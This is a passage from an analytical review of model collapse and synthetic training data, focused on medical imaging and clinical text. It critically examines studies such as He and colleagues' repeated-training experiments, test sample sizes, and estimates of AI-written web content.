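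In other studies, generated images failed to beat simpler methods. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* covers seven ways to generate images of injuries. The dataset had only 362 photographs of actors and manikins with simulated wounds. The baseline was AugMix, which distorts and blends copies of real images with almost no computation.

In the version of the test that trained the whole classifier, images from an OpenAI generator lowered average sensitivity on four of the five tasks, by 8 to 27 percentage points. The most consistent generator raised it on four tasks, by 1 to 9 points, and lowered it by 1 point on the fifth. No generator beat AugMix on all five tasks. In the same study's comparison on photographs of welds, with 500 real images per class, AugMix beat all five generators tested.

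The choice of generator matters for X-rays too. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) reports that images from a new generator, ChexGen, gave consistent gains, while images from an older one, RoentGen, made no significant difference. Using more generated images can also make classifiers worse. *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained only on generated faces of children with rare diseases did best with an intermediate number of images.

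### Realistic records with little variety

Generated records can match real ones in overall proportions and still vary too little. Achterberg, Haas and Spruit (2024), in *On the evaluation of synthetic longitudinal electronic health records*, used two generators to produce medical histories based on those of 18,245 patients with heart disease. The proportions of each sex and race, and of deaths in hospital, closely matched the real ones. But when the researchers plotted the records so that similar patients lay close together, the generated patients formed small clouds inside the larger clouds of real ones. They interpret this as mode collapse. A neural network told generated records from real ones with 83% accuracy for one generator and 89% for the other, where guessing would give 50%.

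This lack of variety hardly affected performance on two prediction tasks. In predicting deaths in hospital, models trained on generated records had an AUROC of 0.56 or 0.57, 0.01 below those trained on real records. In predicting the next diagnosis, accuracy was 31% with either kind of data. Achterberg and colleagues conclude that low variety may not matter for some tasks. Their tasks are weak evidence for this, because if a model predicts little better than chance even with real data, worse data can't lower its score much.

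The experiment also provides almost no evidence about rare diseases, because individual rare diseases could no longer be identified in the data given to the generators. To simplify the data, the researchers had merged more than 13,000 diagnosis codes into broad chapters and dropped three chapters that were extremely rare in these patients, including congenital anomalies.

Low variety may also threaten privacy. If the training data include only one patient with a rare combination of traits, a generator can omit that combination or reproduce it closely, which may expose the patient. Koul and colleagues warn that generated cancer datasets often copy such combinations. Achterberg and colleagues found little risk when they tried to infer age, sex or race from their generated records, but they did not test patients with unusual histories separately.

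### How many real cases a test needs

A convincing test needs real patients, preferably from another hospital, whose data played no part in building the generator or the classifier. It should compare the classifier trained with generated data to one trained on the same real cases, for the same number of steps, with the best ordinary augmentation or weighting. The researchers should set the decision threshold before the test and report sensitivity and false alarms for each disease.

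Having enough true cases is the hardest requirement to meet. When two classifiers examine the same patients, only the cases on which they disagree show which is better. If they disagree on five cases and the new classifier is right every time, a result that one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance 6.3% of the time. With six cases, the figure is 3.1%. A test with fewer than six true cases of a disease therefore cannot show a gain in sensitivity at the usual 5% significance level, even if the new classifier finds every case and the old one finds none.

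In practice, a new classifier will also miss some cases that the old one found. The table gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of a significant result, assuming that the new classifier misses 5% of cases in this way.

| Newly found | Newly missed | Gain in sensitivity | True cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 20 points | about 57 |
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | about 155 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | about 469 |

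If a condition appears in one report in 1,000, a hospital would need about 155,000 reports to find 155 true cases. It can instead collect known cases, as long as it measures false alarms separately on ordinary patients.

Testing on unusual forms of the disease requires far more true cases. A test needs 59 true cases for a 95% chance of including at least one example of a form that makes up 5% of them. Detecting a 10-point gain in that form alone would take about 3,100. Koul and colleagues suggest that sensitivity should fall by no more than 5% in any underrepresented group. Just measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within five points takes about 246 true cases in each group.

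For many rare diseases, too few patients may be available to test each disease separately. Researchers can then pool several diseases in one test, but a gain would show only that generated data helps on average, and diagnosis could still get worse for some of the diseases.

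## 2026: repeated training on medical text and images

The medical studies described so far cover one round of generation. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on real clinical notes, X-ray reports and X-rays, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. They conclude that rare but critical findings vanish while the models grow more confident. The collapse in their experiments is severe, but their text models always favored likely outputs, and their figures for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), one of their main examples, contradict one another.

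The main experiments used replacement and ran for four rounds after round 0. Each new text model started from the same pretrained weights, so the damage cannot come from fine-tuning one model repeatedly. He and colleagues describe the loop as an accelerated version of what might happen in hospitals, where old human-written records would normally stay in the archive.

### Clinical text

The largest experiment used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, and 216,307 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public archive from a Boston hospital. The model received only the heading "Findings" and wrote the rest of each report. By round 4 its output contained about 200 different words, down from 12,078, and 95% of the reports followed a narrow template. The words mass, nodule and fracture did not appear in the sample the researchers checked. The reports still mentioned pneumonia,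 effusion (fluid around the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

The missing findings were already rare in the real data. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) reports a fracture in 1.7% of the archive's studies and a lung lesion, the label that covers masses and nodules, in 2.7%. Effusion appears in 23.3%. A sample of 100 real reports would lack both rare labels only about 1% of the time, so even if the researchers checked only that many, the absence probably reflects a real loss.

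Chance can't explain that loss. About 3,700 of the real reports (1.7%) describe a fracture. If each model learned its training data perfectly and sampled from the unaltered distribution, the probability of losing all of them within five rounds would be below 1 in $10^{400}$. But the researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.7, with top-k set to 50 and top-p to 0.95. If a single token determines whether a report describes a fracture, the temperature alone would cut the 3,700 reports to about 660 in the first generated set, 55 in the second, two in the third and none in the fourth.

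Imperfect learning may also have removed some fractures. He et al. did not run a text loop with plain sampling, so they cannot say how much truncation contributed.

Some of the mentions of disease that disappeared from the later models' reports may have been statements that the patient did not have the disease. Radiologists often rule out several conditions in one sentence, and a simple keyword search counts every condition they name. This could also help explain why 88% of real reports that mentioned pneumonia also mentioned effusion, which He and colleagues take as a genuine medical relationship.

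A second experiment used 790 notes from several specialties. Each total word count in this table is the number of unique words divided by their published share of the text.

| | Total words | Unique words | Unique medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 447,000 | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| Generated set 1 | 260,000 | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
| Generated set 2 | 274,000 | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
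| Generated set 3 | 287,000 | 7,494 | 303 | 440 |
| Generated set 4 | 288,000 | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

The first generated set was much shorter than the real notes, which probably explains part of the initial drop in medical terms. But the number of medical terms then fell by half between the first and fourth generated sets, although all four were similar in length.

A larger and newer model failed in a different way. He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, on 800 of 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients from a Beijing hospital. Its vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words, but terms that distinguish the subtypes of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Someone monitoring only vocabulary size would have thought the notes were becoming richer.

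He and colleagues attribute the growth partly to irrelevant invented words and partly to recycled stock phrases. The first explanation fits better, because the share of unique words and the variety of phrases both rose. The sampling settings may have contributed here too. Besides truncation, the researchers used a penalty on repeated words, which can push a model toward strange ones.

The 78.5% fall is also measured per 1,000 words, so it doesn't separate lost terms from longer notes. A note padded to about 4.7 times its original length would show the same fall without losing any terms.

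In a third kind of task, GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, wrote discharge instructions from a patient's diagnoses and medication lists. These inputs were real in every round, and only the instructions in the training data came from the previous model. Useful advice, such as how to take a medicine or when to return for a check-up, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 instances per 1,000 words. The overlap between a patient's information and the resulting instructions fell by 99.1%. The real inputs therefore gave little protection, because each model learned from its training data to ignore them.

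He et al. use "confidence" to mean low perplexity on a model's own output. Repetitive reports and a low temperature both lower perplexity, so a drop in perplexity does not show that the model has become more certain of any diagnosis.

### Reports written from real X-rays

He and colleagues next tested whether real images could keep the text accurate. They used R2GenGPT, which connects an image-recognition network to the language model Llama 2, and trained it on 9,781 chest X-rays with their reports. From round 1 on, the previous model wrote the reports, but the X-rays stayed real. They trained only a small part of the image network and left the language model unchanged.

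The share of distinct reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%, or about 88 different texts for 9,781 X-rays. Vocabulary shrank from 8,186 words to 94. Average length stayed at about 68 words, but the decoding settings forced every report to contain between 80 and 120 tokens.

Beam search with three candidates produced all the reports, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of repeated training from that of the decoding method either.

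The models also missed more disease. Sensitivity for effusion fell from 83% to nearly zero. Sensitivity for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), edema and cardiomegaly ended below 10%. The false reassurance rate, the share of reports that listed no acute finding even though the X-ray showed a critical condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

That rate of 40.3% probably understates the danger to sick patients. By round 4 the models called 95.2% of all X-rays normal, almost regardless of what the images showed. The description by He and colleagues suggests that they calculated the rate as a share of all reports. If so, about 42% of the X-rays showed a critical condition, and nearly all of those patients received a reassuring report.

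The pneumothorax figures are harder to interpret. The abstract lists pneumothorax among the rare findings that vanish, and sensitivity for it fell from 82% to 30%. Yet He and colleagues also report that pneumothorax detection rose from 34.2% to 95.2% of all X-rays, which they attribute to hallucination.

These numbers cannot all describe the same thing. If 95.2% of reports diagnosed a pneumothorax almost regardless of the image, the models would catch about 95% of true cases. But average sensitivity across the five critical findings fell to 8%, so sensitivity for any one of them could be at most 40%.

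The higher figure most likely counts reports that rule out a pneumothorax as cases of one. Radiologists expressly rule out pneumothorax in 18.6% of the archive's studies and report one in only 4.1%. He and colleagues searched the 30 characters before each keyword for a negation to recognize such denials when measuring sensitivity. In a stock sentence such as "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax", the "no" is within 30 characters of the first two conditions but 42 characters before "pneumothorax", so the search would miss it and count a pneumothorax.

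If He and colleagues used the same search, or none, for the detection rate, a few reassuring reports repeated thousands of times would produce the strange result. That repetition would also explain why the share of reports that appeared to find a pneumothorax and the share that called the X-ray normal were both exactly 95.2%. In that case, the models had probably stopped recognizing the condition, though their reports still contained the word.

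Effusion does not fit the abstract's claim much better. He and colleagues listed it among the vanishing rare findings in the first version, of 19 January 2026, and kept the claim in a revision in early February. But effusion is one of the archive's most common findings, with a frequency of 23.3%, and it survived in the GPT-2 reports.

He and colleagues also give inconsistent figures, 55% and 70%, for the fall in a composite safety score. The score averages sensitivity, freedom from hallucination and a measure of usefulness. It went from 0.843 to 0.381, which is a fall of 55%. A fall of 70% would leave about 0.25, which is impossible because the reported sensitivity of 8% and hallucination rate of 20% already contribute 0.29.

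Report generators can neglect rare findings even without repeated training. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) describes models that write reports from three-dimensional CT scans and rely on templates. Their sensitivity was between 0% and 8.8% for the rarest quarter of findings and between 19% and 30% for the most common quarter. A system that first identified findings and then wrote the report had a sensitivity of about 62% for both groups.

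This kind of mode collapse does not fully explain the R2GenGPT result, since the round 0 model wrote varied reports and had an average sensitivity of 80%. But if a generator already tends to write templated reports, the next model will be trained on even more of them.

### Generated X-rays

The image experiment comes closer to plain sampling, because the model received no text or diagnosis to follow and the researchers describe no setting that reduces variety to improve quality. He and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,534 chest X-rays, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, and replaced the whole set with generated images in each round. FID rose from 22.9 to 51.3, 78.8 and then 115.9 as the images lost contrast, sharp boundaries and the texture of disease.

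The share of men rose from 53% to 70%. With 5,534 images per round, chance would typically move this share by only one or two percentage points over four rounds, so the loop must contain a systematic error. The generator may favor male features. It also doesn't assign a sex to its synthetic patients, so sex has to be estimated from the images, and this estimate may become less reliable as the images deteriorate.

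Ages also narrowed toward 60. When the researchers later used real data for three quarters of every training set, the age distribution was still 7.6 years from the original on average, compared with 10.3 years without real data. If errors add up, repeated training with that much real data can produce only about a third more error than a single round. Most of the age error therefore seems to come from the generator or the age estimates rather than from repeated training.

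To track disease, He and colleagues ran a classifier on the images. It found cardiomegaly in 64.8% of the real X-rays, while *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports cardiomegaly in 20% of the archive as a whole. The smaller set may have come from sicker patients, but the classifier may also flag the condition too often, which would make its counts on generated images doubtful too.

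The table compares how common each finding was in the archive with what happened to it in the three X-ray experiments. The archive figures come from the two sources on MIMIC-CXR. A dash means that He and colleagues describe no clear result for that finding.

| Finding | Share of archive | GPT-2 reports | Reports from real X-rays | Generated X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 1.7% | absent | – | – |
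| Lung lesion | 2.7% | absent | – | – |
| Pneumothorax | 4.1% | – | sensitivity 82% to 30% | – |
| Consolidation | 5% | – | sensitivity below 10% | marked decline |
| Edema | 13% | – | sensitivity below 10% | – |
| Cardiomegaly | 20% | kept | sensitivity below 10% | stable |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 21% | – | reported almost never | stable |
| Lung opacity | 22.3% | – | – | increasingly rare |
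| Pleural effusion | 23.3% | kept | sensitivity near zero | stable |

Only the GPT-2 reports clearly follow the expected order, losing rare findings first. The models that wrote reports from X-rays lost common findings too, which looks more like late collapse. In the generated X-rays, consolidation and lung opacity both declined, although opacity is more than four times as common.

### Classifiers trained on the generated X-rays

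He and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on 5,000 real X-rays and another on 5,000 generated ones, then tested both on 500 real X-rays. The classifiers trained on generated X-rays had a lower AUROC, by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for both effusion and fractures. The researchers suggest that generated images lack the precise anatomical detail these diagnoses require.

The losses for the two rare findings are much less certain than the loss for effusion. If the test set resembled the whole archive, it contained about 14 lesions, nine fractures and 117 effusions. At an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error would be about 0.08 for lesions, 0.10 for fractures and 0.03 for effusion. The best evidence of harm is therefore for effusion, a common condition.

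Some of the loss may also come from wrong labels. The image generator did not produce diagnoses, so the training labels for its images must have come from elsewhere, presumably a classifier. Mistakes in those labels would lower AUROC even if the images were good.

He and colleagues estimate that a drop of 0.08 to 0.13 in AUROC means about 5% to 10% lower sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate. But the loss can be much larger. If a classifier's scores for patients with and without the condition form two equally wide bell curves, a fall in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.72 cuts sensitivity from 57% to 32% at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

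Generated images did not reliably help when real ones were scarce. Adding 4,000 of them to 1,000 real X-rays improved detection slightly for some conditions and worsened it for others. This agrees with the mixed results from single-round studies of medical images. The result leaves open whether a generator that could produce images of a chosen diagnosis would have done better.

### Physicians as editors

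To test usefulness directly, two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they considered them clinically acceptable. Four models had each written one summary for each of 25 patients, and the physicians did not know which model had written which. The first model was trained on real summaries. He and colleagues call it generation 1 in this experiment, but it corresponds to round 0 elsewhere in their paper.

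| Model | Text changed | Generated text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0, trained on real summaries | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| Round 1 | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| Rounds 2 and 3 | 87.6% on average | below 22% |

The decline between round 1 and round 2 is large, and the two physicians agreed fairly well with each other. But the model trained on real data was already poor, since the physicians had to change more than half of its text. A hospital would be unlikely to deploy such a model, and the study can't show how quickly a good one would deteriorate. With only 25 patients, it also can't show whether summaries of rare diseases got worse faster than others.

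He and colleagues also argue that human review fails in practice because busy doctors can miss problems in fluent text. Their study does not test this. The physicians' task was to edit, and they rewrote most of the bad text. If a hospital stored those edited summaries, the next model would train largely on human writing, whereas the experiments fed every summary back into training without correction. Any forecast therefore depends on how carefully doctors check generated notes during an ordinary shift.

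### Three remedies

He and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-2, with 5,000 X-ray reports per round, and on the X-ray generator. The first mixed real and generated data, with the real share fixed at 25%, 50% or 75%. The second used only generated data and increased it from 10,000 reports in round 1 to 25,000 in round 4. The third, which they call quality-aware filtering, fixed the real share at 25% and selected which real and generated items to include.

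For text, the filter used a larger language model to turn each report into a list of numbers. It favored generated reports whose numbers were close to those of real reports, and real reports whose numbers were far from the rest. Favoring unusual real reports should help protect rare cases, much like the added tail examples in *A Tale of Tails*.

The table shows the results for text in round 4. The round 0 perplexity follows from the published ratios.

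| Training data | Perplexity on real reports | Words in output |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0, real reports only | about 5.4 | 6,025 |
| Generated only, 5,000 reports | 211.5 | 62 |
| Generated only, growing to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.19 | 43 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.09 | 93 |

(He and colleagues also give the starting vocabulary as 3,611 words.) Perplexity improved further as the share of real data rose, to 6.81 at 50% and 6.21 at 75%.

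Real data helped by one measure but not the other. With 25% real reports, the model predicted real text almost as well as the round 0 model did, but its output contained only 43 different words, fewer than with no real data. Filtering raised this to 93, only nine more than training on the growing set of generated reports, which He and colleagues count as a failed remedy.

Each mixed training set included 1,250 fresh real reports, so the model was trained on far more than 43 distinct words. Perplexity is calculated from the model's full probability distribution, but its output includes only what the sampling method allows. Three quarters of the training set probably consisted of almost identical reports, which made their template by far the most probable output, and truncated sampling then excluded most alternatives.

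A calculation for fractures shows how this can happen. If 1,250 of the 5,000 training reports are fresh, plain sampling would keep the share of training reports that mention a fracture close to 1.7%, with a typical error of about 16% of that value. If a temperature of 0.7 acts on a single choice, as before, that share settles at about 0.46%, nearly all of it from the fresh reports. Only about 0.046% of the generated reports then mention a fracture, or about two in a set of 5,000 instead of 85.

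The remedy experiments thus give the best evidence in the paper that sampling, and not just missing information, narrowed the text. Generating reports from the same mixed-data model with plain sampling would be a simple test of this. If the rare words returned, that would show that the model had learned them and that the decoding settings had kept them out of the reports.

He and colleagues conclude that more generated data makes the damage worse, because perplexity was higher with the growing set. The evidence for this is weak, since the constant set's average of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209, which is larger than the difference between the two averages. The growing set also preserved slightly more words and more medical terms, 30 compared with 18. More generated data didn't prevent collapse, but the experiment doesn't show that it sped collapse up.

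Increasing the number of generated X-rays from 500 to 2,500 lowered the final FID only from 192 to about 172, and the share of men reached 74.2% either way. Filtering a mix with 25% real data improved its FID by 40%, to about that of an unfiltered mix with 50% real data.

The results of He and colleagues do not support the claim in their discussion that only filtering combined with real data maintained diagnostic integrity. For text, an unfiltered mix with 75% real data had a lower perplexity than the filtered mix, and 93 words are far too few for useful radiology reports. The study also does not report sensitivity for individual diseases under any remedy, so the effect of filtering on rare findings is unknown.

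### Medical answers and labels

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, repeated the process with questions about medical research. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 5,000 questions, each with a passage of source text. In one chain, every new model trained on its predecessor's answers, while in a control chain, every model trained again on the original human answers. Unlike He and colleagues, they continued from the previous model's weights, so the control measures how much change comes from repeated fine-tuning alone.

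They ran each chain twice and tested all the models on the same 1,000 expert-labeled questions. The disease and chemical scores below are F1 scores, which compare the names in a model's answer with those in the reference answer. The next row shows the average share of named diseases and chemicals that also appear in the source text.

| Change from round 0 to round 3 | 0.5B, own answers | 0.5B, human answers | 3B, own answers | 3B, human answers |
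|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease score | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| Chemical score | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Names found in the source text | −16 points | +5 points | −24 points | +9 points |
| Length of answer, in words | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.2 | −4.6 |

Repeated fine-tuning therefore explains little of the decline. The answers stayed fluent. They also did not become more repetitive, which is unsurprising because the decoding rules banned any repeated three-token sequence. The larger model declined more, but two model sizes from one family are not enough to establish a trend.

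Bhandari and Lingthep used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token that the rules allow, so random sampling cannot have caused the loss of correct names. Greedy decoding also favors likely outputs as strongly as possible, and they did not run a chain with plain sampling for comparison.

The scores require exact matches, so a correct synonym counts as an error, and a disease absent from the source text is not necessarily a mistake. Bhandari and Lingthep warn against reading the results as rates of clinical hallucination. They also averaged the scores over all diseases, which could hide the loss of a rare one.

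*Clinical Model Autophagy*, a viewpoint article from April 2026, applies the idea of a self-consuming loop to hospital records. It describes a theoretical risk and reports no new experiments. It treats collapse from generated data as inevitable, but the proofs show this only for schemes such as replacement.

Repeated training can also damage labels even when all the images are real. *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* describes a model that outlines the spinal cord in medical scans. Normally, the researchers inspect its outlines and correct the bad ones before using them to train the next version. When they skipped this step and trained on the automatic outlines alone, the new model underestimated the cord's average cross-sectional area in healthy people for all six types of scan. Its measurements also varied more between types of scan than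 those of a model trained on both automatic and manual outlines.

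## 2025 to 2026: signs of collapse outside the laboratory

In the experiments on medical text and images, researchers knew how much generated data each model received. On the web and in hospital archives, they have to estimate the amount, because generated text is mixed with human writing and usually unlabeled.

### Generated text on the web

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center in the United States found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of English-language web pages in July 2026 (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026). Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the figure was 35%. They drew 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

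The 35% figure is the less certain of the two because only 10% to 15% of pages give a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center acknowledges in its methodology that these pages are not a random subset of the web. If the dated pages were typical, the two figures together would mean that only about a quarter of the pages in the July snapshot were newer than ChatGPT. If half were newer, only about 19% of the new pages would show signs of AI.

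The researchers used Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (fully generated), and counted every page that scored at least 0.2. Open Pangram agreed with the developer's commercial detector on 96% of pages, but people wrote most of the pages, so two detectors would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all by mistake.

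Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, arrived at much higher figures from 5.1 million Common Crawl pages. They estimate that AI had written or edited about 24% of pages in all languages by August 2026, and 33% of pages only in English. They also used Open Pangram, but corrected for its errors. If a detector catches a share s of generated pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the share F that it flags and the true generated share p are related by

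$$F = ps + (1-p)f, \qquad p = \frac{F-f}{s-f}.$$

For English, the detector flags about 72% of generated text (s) and wrongly flags about 4.5% of human text (f), so a flagged share of 26.6% would mean a true share of about 33%. The full model adds a second detector for English and lets the error rates vary with features such as language, text length and type of site. Visokay and colleagues estimated the rate of false alarms from pages older than 2022 and the rate of missed cases from texts of known authorship.

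This correction may explain only part of the gap between the two studies. If Pew's version of the detector also caught 72% of generated pages, correcting its 10% would give only about 13%. The detector would have to miss over 70% of generated pages to account for the whole gap. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with little text, removed menus and set a threshold that flagged more human-written pages, and so probably more lightly edited ones.

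| | Pages | Date | Written or edited with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated since ChatGPT | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only | August 2026 | 33% |

The 17% estimate for pages with no English is the least reliable. The detector caught only 36% of generated text in languages other than English, in a test that used output from 2023 models. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test collections covered.

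How much generated text a developer collects also depends on which pages they use. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI wrote or edited 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. They put the share at 27.5% on the sites with the weakest connections to the rest of the web and 11.6% on the most central ones. A developer who favors established sites will therefore collect less generated text, but may miss rare subjects that only small sites cover.

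### Generated text in medical records

Figures for hospitals usually count the institutions using AI, not the amount of text it generates. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), a study with authors from the federal health technology office, surveyed 2,174 hospitals. In 2024, 31.5% used generative AI and another 24.7% planned to within a year. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, such as sepsis warnings, in 2024.

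Ambient documentation is the use most relevant to model collapse. Software records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) estimates that 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic, the country's largest records system, had adopted it by June 2025. The researchers counted every hospital in a health system if the system was using or installing such a tool, so the true figure may be lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes a 2026 industry survey in which 68% of health systems used AI for clinical notes.

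The share of notes that AI drafts could be far smaller. If 60% of hospitals had the software, a third of their doctors used it, and those doctors used it for half of their notes, AI would draft 10% of all notes. These drafts also differ from the output in most collapse experiments, because each starts from a real conversation and a doctor can correct it.

### How realistic the experiments are

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications. They argue that its most alarming forms depend on conditions unlike those at leading AI companies. In real training, as they describe it, computing power, dataset size and data quality all increase. Generated data accumulates beside real data, and the real share of the total falls. Scenarios in which generated data replaces real data do not fit this description, because existing web data remains after a model is trained.

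Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same standard to reassuring results. The stability proof by Bertrand and colleagues assumes that each model continues training from its predecessor's parameters, and Schaeffer's group knows of no leading model trained this way.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ask how long collapse would take. In the simple model of repeated sampling, where each learner copies the frequencies in its data, they give the expected number of rounds before only one outcome remains as proportional to

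$$D \times H,$$

where D is the number of items in the dataset and H is the entropy of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. (With many possible outcomes, the formula is too high, because under genetic drift all items descend from a single original after about 2D rounds on average. For a quadrillion tokens, this makes no practical difference.)

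Rare cases can disappear long before total collapse. In the same model, a condition with five reports has about a 45% chance of disappearing by the eleventh generated set, whether the dataset has 5,000 items or a quadrillion.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare data to disappear, though they cannot say how much or how quickly. This forecast rests on their judgment rather than on measurements. They also expect average error on real data to stay bounded, though scaling laws may change. When they wrote, they knew of no work linking the way data accumulates to any form of collapse other than rising average error.

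Their conditions fit large AI companies better than hospitals. A hospital that trains a model on its own notes has a much smaller archive, may see only a few cases of a rare disease, and may have to delete old records under privacy laws. Near-complete replacement of old data is therefore more plausible in a hospital than on the web.

### Training on a moderate share of generated text

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, a team mostly from Meta, trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, most of them on mixtures of real and generated text. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 200 billion tokens. The real data were unfiltered web pages. For the main experiments, the language model Mistral-7B produced the generated text by either rewriting web pages or writing new textbook chapters on subjects taken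 from the web.

With larger datasets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30%. Textbook chapters were less useful. Models trained only on them had a notably higher loss than models trained only on web text, and a mixture with two thirds textbook text was also worse. A mixture with one third textbook text became better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens.

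The difference may arise because rewriting keeps much of a real page's content, while a new textbook chapter draws mainly on the generator's training. Rewriting also cleaned up the text, which Kang and colleagues compare to aggressive filtering. The benefit might therefore be smaller when measured against web text that a developer had already filtered well.

The results show that a substantial share of generated text need not harm average performance in one round, but they provide much less evidence about rare cases. The main measure averaged the loss over 15 text collections, and none of the trained models' output was used to train another model. The generated text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web. Words that were common in the test data but scarce in the training data, such as some Danish and Turkish ones, raised the loss for every training set, including the real one.

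Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, report a lower safe share of generated text. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on mixtures containing up to 50% generated text. Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% generated text, but fell by 8% to 15% when the share exceeded 30%. Mathematical reasoning declined the most.

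Kang and colleagues got the best results with about 30% generated text, while Du and colleagues found that serious damage began at about that share. The difference may be due to the material, since Kang's team used real pages rewritten by another model and Du's team used unfiltered answers from the model they were training. Larger models tolerated generated text better in Du's experiments with Pythia models, but not in Kang's experiments at Meta.

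There are two other reasons for caution about the Pythia results. Du and colleagues describe Shumailov and colleagues' work as a study of image generation, although it included a language experiment. They also claim that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, worsens two to three rounds before accuracy does. Their longest chains had only three rounds of mixed training, too few to establish such a pattern.

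### Variety on the web and in deployed models

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked for a loss of variety in web text. They sampled newly archived English pages from 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025 and took the longest paragraph from each. By the end of that period, a detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

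To compare meaning, the researchers turned each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and measured the similarity between pairs of texts, where 1 would mean that the two vectors pointed in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for the others, a relative difference of 33%. Both averages are very low, so typical AI pages were still quite unlike one another. AI pages may also cover fewer subjects because people use AI more for some purposes, such as marketing, so the models may not be the only cause of the difference.

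Pages were also more similar in meaning in months with more AI text (correlation 0.47). The correlation for writing style was 0.24, which was not statistically significant. With only 33 months of data, no correlation below about 0.34 could be significant, so the study does not rule out a modest loss of stylistic variety.

Some phrases common in AI writing have become more frequent. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues counted about 12 uses of typical AI vocabulary, such as "delve" and "tapestry", per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023, 21 in the second half, and 26 in 2026. Most of the increase therefore depends on the figure for the first half of 2023, when few pages could have been new enough to count. Em dashes rose later, from about 4 per 10,000 words in the second half of 2023 to 11 in 2026.

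These are signs that generated text is changing the web, but they are not yet evidence of model collapse. A single model trained only on human writing can also favor certain words and subjects. To detect collapse, researchers would need to show that later models lost variety because they learned from earlier models' output.

Leading language models have kept improving through 2026, even as generated text has spread. This is good evidence against a general collapse, which would lower average performance. Generated web text could still be harmful, because developers have also increased computing power and improved their data and training methods, which could hide the harm. A better test would compare two models that differed only in how much generated text they were trained on.

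The improvement is even weaker evidence about rare cases, because they barely affect an average score. Losses have also had little time to build up. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that AI text made up only about 11% of the web in January 2025.

### A hypothesis about hospital records

*Clinical Model Autophagy*, a viewpoint article by Pei Fan Shih, predicts that a model repeatedly trained on hospital records will gradually stop recognizing rare diseases, even though these diseases remain as common among patients as before. Shih calls this interpretative drift. It differs from ordinary dataset shift, in which the patients or their diseases change.

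In a thought experiment by Shih, a future model reading a cancer scan correctly reports that a lesion has an uptake value of 12.4 but describes this as normal activity instead of advancing cancer. The accurate number and fluent wording make a busy doctor less likely to notice the mistake. Shih says that nobody has observed such a chain of events at scale.

The experiments by He and colleagues make part of the hypothesis plausible, because their models missed more disease even when the X-rays remained real. But those models learned from uncorrected reports generated with beam search.

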